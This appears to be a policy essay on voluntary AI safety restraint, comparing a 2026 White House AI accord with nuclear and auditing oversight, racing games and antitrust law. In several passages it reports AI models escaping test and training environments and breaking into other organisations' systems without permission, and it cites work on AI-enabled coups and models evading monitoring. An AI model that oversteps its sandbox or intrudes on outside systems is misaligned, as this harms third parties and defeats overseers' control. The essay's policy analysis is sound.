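Peer review among American auditors was weak, even though accountants have licences, exams and a long tradition of duty to the public. Beginning in 1977, firms that audited listed companies agreed to have another firm review their work every three years. In 25 years, no reviewer failed one of the biggest firms. Each firm chose its own reviewer, and the largest ones mostly reviewed one another. Reviewers skipped audits that had led to lawsuits, which were the ones most likely to be bad. The profession also paid for the board that supervised the scheme.

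The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding enormous debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. About a month after the bankruptcy, Deloitte, another big accounting firm, completed its regular review of Andersen and passed the firm.

In 2002, Congress replaced the system through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board had to inspect the largest audit firms every year, and could fine auditors or ban them from auditing such companies.

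The change seems to have helped. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those in countries whose governments refused to allow inspections. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. But a public overseer has weaknesses too. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG partners obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from people the firm had hired from the board. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

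A big accounting firm's survival never really depended on how the others behaved. When Andersen collapsed, the other four took over most of its clients. A nuclear operator had nothing similar to gain from a rival's meltdown.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's nearest equivalent of INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* describes it as a nonprofit meant to encourage discussion and action on AI safety. Members share information about threats and flaws, and the Forum publishes guidance on topics such as testing models for dangerous abilities. It could have passed on a warning like the one that never reached Three Mile Island. But it does not inspect or rate its members, so their chief executives don't face the embarrassment of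 a low rating.

The founders had just made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which included having outsiders test their models before release. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had made these commitments, using what each had published about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On the commitment to protect models from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, but in that case outsiders can't tell whether they kept their promise.

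### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

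Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits". *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) quotes most of them in full. The accord's text contained no dates. On 3 December, company representatives met the government's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

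| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking into systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
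| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies are also due to deliver plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). In September, they agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve.

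A company that ignores these commitments faces no stated penalty, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The deadlines are also voluntary. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim to" hold the board meetings by the end of January. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

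The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire an auditor by the end of December but have until the end of January to adopt the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably use. This may be harmless, since an auditor could help a company find gaps in its draft standards. But a company could also choose an auditor first and then agree with that auditor on how demanding the standards will be.

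### Is the accord worth having?

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Trump's adviser David Sacks was more enthusiastic, saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

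There is a reasonable case for the accord. The companies can revise their standards much faster than Congress could pass a law, and Congress had not agreed on one. The fourth layer gives directors a personal reason to pay attention, because a committee that has received a written warning can't easily claim later that it knew nothing. The December meeting is also some evidence that the promises did not lapse as soon as the publicity ended. Semafor's reporter thought it "adds heft" to the agreement, in a passage that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reproduces.

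A public promise can have legal force even when the document containing it does not. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and advertising an independent audit that never took place might count as deception. An injured person's lawyer could also cite the four layers as evidence of what a careful developer does. But Duball observes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the commission when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

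The most damaging criticism is that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes it in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026). The accord's wording supports him, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company decides to review 1% of the actions its AI agents take, an auditor who confirms that it does so has done everything the accord calls for, even if a careful expert would want 50%. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, measure a plant against standards that its own managers did not write.

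The first two layers also depend on executives acting on warnings. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings from staff months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. OpenAI evidently had people who could spot the danger. A board committee and an outside auditor, had they received the warnings, might have forced the executives to respond.

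Nuclear operators reduced risks partly through voluntary inspection, though they were also subject to liability and regulation at the time. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, therefore went too far when he told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between AI developers would reduce the risks. Two of the accord's signatories, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, each called it "a start", and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

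The government has not decided what comes next. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had 120 days from mid-October to advise on how to handle the technology, and that it asked the president's science advisers to study the risks. Its deadline falls about two weeks after the January deadlines.

### Are AI companies hostages of each other?

AI companies have at least one of the problems that INPO was set up to solve, which is that similar failures happen at different companies. Models escaped from test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, much as valves stuck open at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. An engineer who had investigated one of these escapes could probably find similar weaknesses at the other companies in a few days.

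However, rival companies would have to let that engineer in. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission urged oil companies to create their own version of INPO. The commission recognised that this would be harder for oil companies, partly because nuclear operators had mostly sold electricity in separate regions and had few secrets from one another. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers. They could limit the visits to subjects where secrecy has little commercial value, such as how to seal a test environment, and use inspectors whose contracts bar them from working for a competitor for a year or two.

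It is harder to give AI companies a motive for peer inspection. In the invented nuclear example, each operator lost $2 billion if a rival had an accident. An AI company may instead gain customers when a rival suffers an embarrassing failure, as the accounting firms did when Andersen fell, and then it has no selfish reason to help. The class action Duball describes over the break-in at Hugging Face targets only OpenAI. AI companies, unlike reactor operators, don't have to contribute to one another's damages.

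A catastrophe would be different, because the public would probably demand restrictions on every company. But executives will act on that possibility only if they expect a government to impose the restrictions, and Trump has continued to oppose federal legislation. The nuclear operators had just seen the NRC stop licensing new reactors for about a year, and they knew it could close existing ones. The six signatories face no comparable federal regulator.

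### Who would train and discipline the auditors?

*Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the accord does not name any auditors. The accord also does not define what would make an auditor qualified or independent. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and the companies behind them and vouching for the results. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" A stricter definition of an auditor would suit accredited firms like hers, but the question is a good one because anyone can call themselves an AI auditor.

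Hundreds of firms in Britain already sold AI assurance by September 2025, but their customers had no reliable way to tell the good ones from the bad. The British government tried to address this in its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published that month. It considered accrediting whole firms or certifying particular methods of assurance, but thought the technical standards were too unsettled for either, so it chose to start with individual auditors. It planned to bring together professional bodies, companies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills an AI auditor needs, and later to work out a scheme for certifying or registering individuals. It also promised £11 million for research into better methods of assurance.

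This plan is close to Sharma's for AI engineers, but without the compulsory licence. An auditor who breaks a voluntary code could lose a certificate but probably go on working, like software engineers expelled from a professional society. The plan for auditors might still succeed if buyers insist on certified ones. The six signatories could promise now to hire only certified auditors once there are any.

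Auditors need access as well as qualifications. The roadmap acknowledges that companies often withhold information from them for security or commercial secrecy. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only type questions into a model and read the replies will miss a great deal. With access to the model's internal workings, the auditor can attack it more effectively and retrain it to check for hidden dangerous abilities. With access to the company's documents, the auditor can learn which tests its staff ran and how they interpreted the results. The accord leaves each company and its auditor to decide how much access the auditor gets.

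How auditors are paid may matter more than how they are trained. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. The law required the factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they visited later reduced their pollution.

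The auditors in both groups had the same qualifications, so the difference came from the arrangements rather than from training. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat and at Enron. The six companies could, without a new law, pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. They would still need someone to repeat a sample of the audits and publish the names of auditors who got them wrong.

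Auditing frontier AI is also difficult because many of the people skilled enough to do it have worked for one of the companies or would like to. An auditor who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to audit it leniently. Professions usually handle this with waiting periods, but those are expensive for someone a frontier company would pay several million dollars a year.

The table compares the accord, as it stood in early December 2026, with INPO.

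| Feature | INPO | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | One accident, at Three Mile Island | A series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems |
| Members | Every American operator of a commercial reactor | Six companies; Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers are outside |
| Standard | Common to all plants and stricter than the law | Each company's own controls; regular meetings to agree on shared standards |
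| Inspectors | INPO staff and engineers on loan from other operators | An auditor or evaluator whom the company hires |
| Frequency | About every two years | Not stated |
| Rating | 1 to 5 | None |
| Who sees the results | The operator; ratings also go to all members' chief executives | The company's board committee; no duty to publish or to tell the other signatories |
| Peer pressure | Chief executives see one another's ratings every year | Regular meetings, with no ratings to compare |
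| Insurance | Requires membership; premiums reflect ratings | No link |
| Regulator behind it | The NRC, which can fine operators and close plants | No federal licensing body; some duties under state laws |
| Cost of a rival's accident | Shared, through the Price-Anderson Act and the threat of closure | Falls mostly on the company responsible, and rivals may gain customers |

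## Whether restraint survives competition

The White House accord offers nothing to a company that delays a model while its rivals keep developing theirs. Its managers will hold back more readily if they expect those rivals to do the same. Whether that expectation is enough depends on how much a company would gain by racing while the others waited.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies can each hold back or race. The table shows invented payoffs for one of them, counting both its profits and its share of the harm from any disaster.

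| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 6*p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/2. At 60%, holding back is worth 6 and racing 5.6, while at 40%, holding back is worth 4 and racing 4.4. This is what game theorists call a stag hunt: both companies prefer mutual restraint, but they may still race because neither trusts the other to hold back.

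Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market. Racing is then worth 2 more than holding back whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 2 each when they could have had 10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival will hold back still does best by racing. A penalty of 3, in fines or lost staff, would reduce the value of racing alone to 9 and of racing together to −1, making holding back the better choice in both cases.

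Much of the dispute about voluntary restraint is over whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes the pessimistic view in its title. But Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers did too and the companies could check on one another (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A company that means this is in a stag hunt and needs only a reliable way to see what its rivals are doing, but a company that planned to race could say the same thing.

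Extra rivals make restraint harder in either game. Suppose a single racing rival is enough to spoil the benefits for everyone who holds back, and each rival independently holds back with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them hold back is 59% with five rivals (0.9⁵) and 39% with nine. A company in the stag hunt needs this chance to be better than even, so it would hold back against five rivals and race against nine, although it trusts each of them equally. In March 2026 a White House official was pleased that there were "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Having that many competitors is good for customers, but it makes an agreement to hold back harder to sustain.

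### Changing the payoffs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, lists five things that encourage companies to cooperate in such games. One is greater trust, which raises *p*. The other four each change one payoff: a larger benefit from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from holding back alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse result when everybody races.

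In the stag hunt, a small change in payoffs can make restraint much easier to justify. If holding back alone were worth 1 instead of 0, a company would need only a one-in-three chance that its rival would hold back too. Companies could get a similar effect by agreeing to wait one month at a time, so that a company whose rival cheated would lose a month instead of a year.

Dario Amodei thinks professionals already change the payoffs through their choice of employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, the other companies then became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This sanction needs no central body, and it could be large because researchers are scarce. But Amodei is not a neutral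 source, and a company will copy a rival's safety team more readily than a rival's decision to delay a model. In the prisoner's dilemma above, losing recruits would have to lower a company's payoff by more than 2 to deter it from racing. If the payoff for racing alone were 30, the loss would have to be more than 20.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a less hopeful model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The teams also have a degree of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing to a safe rival, to 1, where it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

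Suppose two teams can see each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth 0.5*s* to it, or cut its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2 and win, which is worth about *s* − 0.2. Winning is worth more whenever *s* is above 0.4, so the leader can't go higher without provoking the follower to cut its safety. At 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.4 would let the leader raise safety to 0.8. Lowering enmity to 0.2 would let it be completely safe with the original lead.

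Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that teams generally take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. The second finding is a problem for anyone who wants companies to publish their progress. In the model, however, the race ends when one team wins, and no team can make a binding promise. Companies that can check whether a rival has kept a promise have a reason to trust that rival, which the teams in the model lack.

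### When one company misjudges the danger

Companies can release a dangerous model even without greed or mistrust. Suppose several companies all want what is best for the world, and each must decide whether to publish a model that is in fact unsafe. Each has a small chance *p* of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If *n* companies judge independently and any of them can publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 26% for six companies and 64% for twenty. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company determines the outcome.

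The racers in the prisoner's dilemma know they are making things worse, and a big enough penalty will stop them. A company that has misjudged the danger, however, believes it is doing good and may accept a penalty to get the benefits it expects. He Jiankui seems to have believed he was helping the twins whose embryos he edited. A better remedy for misjudgement is to give other people a say in the decision. If the six companies agreed to publish only when at least four of them thought it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall below one in ten thousand.

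The calculation is too favorable to the companies because it treats their mistakes as independent. They hire from the same universities and run similar tests, so if one misses a danger, the others may miss it too. Giving every company a veto could also block useful models. If each of six companies had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful model, at least one would block it 26% of the time.

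Competition makes the curse worse, because people find it easier to believe a model is safe when they will profit from releasing it. This is one reason to have someone outside the company decide, as Saunders's principles recommend. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter had no such outsider, but they agreed to wait for a conference before anyone acted on a private judgement.

### Promises to pause alone

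In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. In the new policy, Anthropic promised a delay only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

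Other companies had already made their restraint conditional on what their competitors did. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote that year that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

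Anthropic gave a fuller defence in its June essay. According to Felstead, it argued that a company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the public discussion that a pause is meant to allow, and that a slowdown which let the least careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. This is a serious argument, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make it, and most of them probably do consider themselves more careful. Under conditional rules, there is also a risk that if one company relaxes its safeguards, a second may relax its own in response, which gives a third an excuse to do the same.

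In practice, developers have shown a little more restraint than their policies suggest. According to Axios, Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In September, OpenAI paused again, halting training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it did so "at a real competitive cost".

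So companies do sometimes pause on their own. But both pauses followed a specific failure, and a company whose agents have just attacked outsiders has selfish reasons to find out why before they do it again. Holding back a model that has not yet misbehaved is a harder test of restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026), but OpenAI continued to build more capable models.

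Appeals to all companies at once have done no better. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked all companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no company paused. Felstead blames the lack of any assurance that others would follow. Amodei gives another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. If he is right, the failure in 2023 is weak evidence about what companies would do today.

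### Agreeing on a limit

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

A shared limit requires a common measure, and OpenAI suggested *perplexity*. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns from a very large collection of documents. Roughly, a model that gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the *loss*.

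Pachocki had published OpenAI's loss figures a few days earlier, acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought loss was a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quoted a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who preferred loss to a limit on computing power because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount.

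In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use *reinforcement learning* to reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

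Kaplan also thought companies could cheat with little sacrifice, by changing the training in ways that worsened the loss figure without weakening the model. A company that obeyed the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and had evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

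Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. It compares open-weight models that had the same perplexity but were released at different times. Their abilities improved about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held at frontier companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would transfer neatly, especially once a limit had pushed companies to work harder on improvements other than perplexity.

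Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki, too, had wanted other measurements alongside loss, so the two companies are fairly close on what to measure. Altman and Brockman left out much of what would make a limit hold. Constantin notes that they did not propose a first limit, say who would check on the companies, or say what would happen to one that broke the rules.

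Amodei's partial answer is for each company to give outside evaluators employee-level access so that they can confirm it is keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. In the stag hunt, this access would give rivals a reason to raise their estimate of *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, rivals would only learn sooner that somebody was racing, unless racing was then penalized.

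### What antitrust law allows

Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, regardless of justification. Felstead warns that a pause could be illegal *per se* because the companies would be promising one another not to develop or sell products.

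Danger to the public is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, which it defended by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and put people at risk. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, and a profession could not decide otherwise. An AI company that defended a pause by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous would be in nearly the same position.

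The court left some room for professional ethics. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, reads this and later cases as allowing courts to apply the rule of reason to a professional standard that meets three conditions. A professional body must issue it, it must not directly affect prices or output, and it must correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge what they are buying. A code that forbade AI engineers to build unsafe systems might qualify. Engineers already have comparable rules. The society's ethics board has advised that an engineer may not remove emergency exit lights from a design to save money, and O'Keefe knew of no antitrust suit against such a rule.

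He claims only that the argument is respectable, and it has an odd gap because only benefits to customers count. Protecting bystanders is not enough to justify a rule. A rule against selling an agent that pays its owner's money to fraudsters would be fairly easy to defend. A rule against a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon would be harder to defend, because the victims would not be customers. A ban on training models above a certain size would also look much more like a limit on output than a ban on unsafe models would.

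For companies, the legal risk grows with the strength of the agreement. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement. It is greatest if they sign a contract with inspections and penalties, which a plaintiff could use as evidence. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. So the design with the least legal risk also gives rivals the least reassurance.

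In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from doing the same with unreleased models.

American antitrust law became less clear just as companies grew more interested in cooperating. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Just Security notes that getting an opinion from either agency often takes months. The agencies invited comments on new guidance in February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center. In July a bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), offered an exemption for companies that share information or make agreements solely to reduce certain security risks,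 such as tampering with a model's training data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Neither measure was clearly meant to cover a general slowdown.

The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption, one that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on progress protects whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slowing it down.

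Private plaintiffs sued without waiting for the government to act. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's call, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damage, so even a weak suit will worry a company's lawyers. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over exemptions suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection. Felstead prefers a law that requires companies to stop at certain thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. This would solve the legal problem, but the restraint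 would no longer be voluntary.

### Developers in other countries

An American agreement would bind only some of the developers who matter. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models as of 3 December. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the open-weight lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

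If the leading companies halved their speed and everyone else kept their pace, a three-month lead would disappear in six months and a six-month lead in a year. If the leaders stopped completely, those leads would disappear in three and six months. The most capable models would then belong to developers who had never agreed to restraint, and anyone could download some of them.

This is probably too gloomy, because the followers depend on the leaders. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If the official is right, a slowdown in America would slow Chinese companies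 too. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* mentions a partnership between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to prevent such copying, which suggests that rivals will cooperate despite antitrust law when doing so protects their own products.

Professional norms can cross borders. Chinese engineers use the internet's common standards, and a Chinese arms-control association joined the call never to create mirror organisms. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including China's Zhipu AI and France's Mistral, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among them. Each signatory set its own thresholds, so a company could keep the promise without slowing down.

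Amodei doubts that companies can settle this part among themselves. The last step of his plan is for the United States and other democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments, and he accepts that checking compliance would be difficult. In November he welcomed American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A Chinese developer that feared democracies would build it first would have the same reason to keep going.

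## Professional norms when AI does the development

Every restraint described so far depends on people, such as an engineer who refuses an order or a chief executive who trusts a rival. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research.

In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its agents, working without human help, finish the research tasks that staff give them. EconoTimes published the figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

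| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI put the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers presumably don't hand over tasks they think are hopeless, so agents were not doing 46% of OpenAI's research. Even so, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished alone had doubled in seven months.

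### Why a refusal may matter less

Some writers on the concentration of power expect AI to weaken anyone whose influence comes from their work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and have fallen when enough of them refused. A leader with AI that could do those jobs would not need their consent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower loss of influence that could happen without anyone plotting it. It argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they depend on people's labour, and will have less reason to do so as AI replaces it.

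A rough calculation shows how this could weaken a walkout. Suppose ten researchers share a project's tasks equally. If agents can do 23% of the tasks alone, the rest would occupy 7.7 people, so the company could lose two researchers without falling behind. At 46%, the rest would occupy 5.4 people, and the company could lose four. In practice, a company with four researchers to spare would give them more to do and would notice if they left. Even so, a pledge to stop work would need more signatures each year to have the same effect.

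Staff may also learn less about what their company is doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team had stopped holding office hours because attendance had fallen. OpenAI treats this as the end of a bottleneck, and it probably is, but people also hear about skipped tests and odd results in such conversations. With fewer of these conversations, staff may notice fewer problems that a whistleblower could report.

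OpenAI replies that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's view in November that "humans are still central to AI development". Good evidence supports this. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output in August, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

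A few senior people decide when to scale and release AI systems. Most researchers have influence because the company needs them to do the work. If AI did that work instead, most researchers could lose their influence even while people remained in charge of AI research. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, Sharma's rule that a licensed engineer must approve each product would become more valuable, because a company could not avoid it by giving the work to agents. The engineer would still have to rely on the agents' account of what they had done.

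Even if staff got a dangerous project stopped, its computing power might just move to other projects. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but growth in similar work on other models offset about 85% of the fall.

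### Codes of conduct for models

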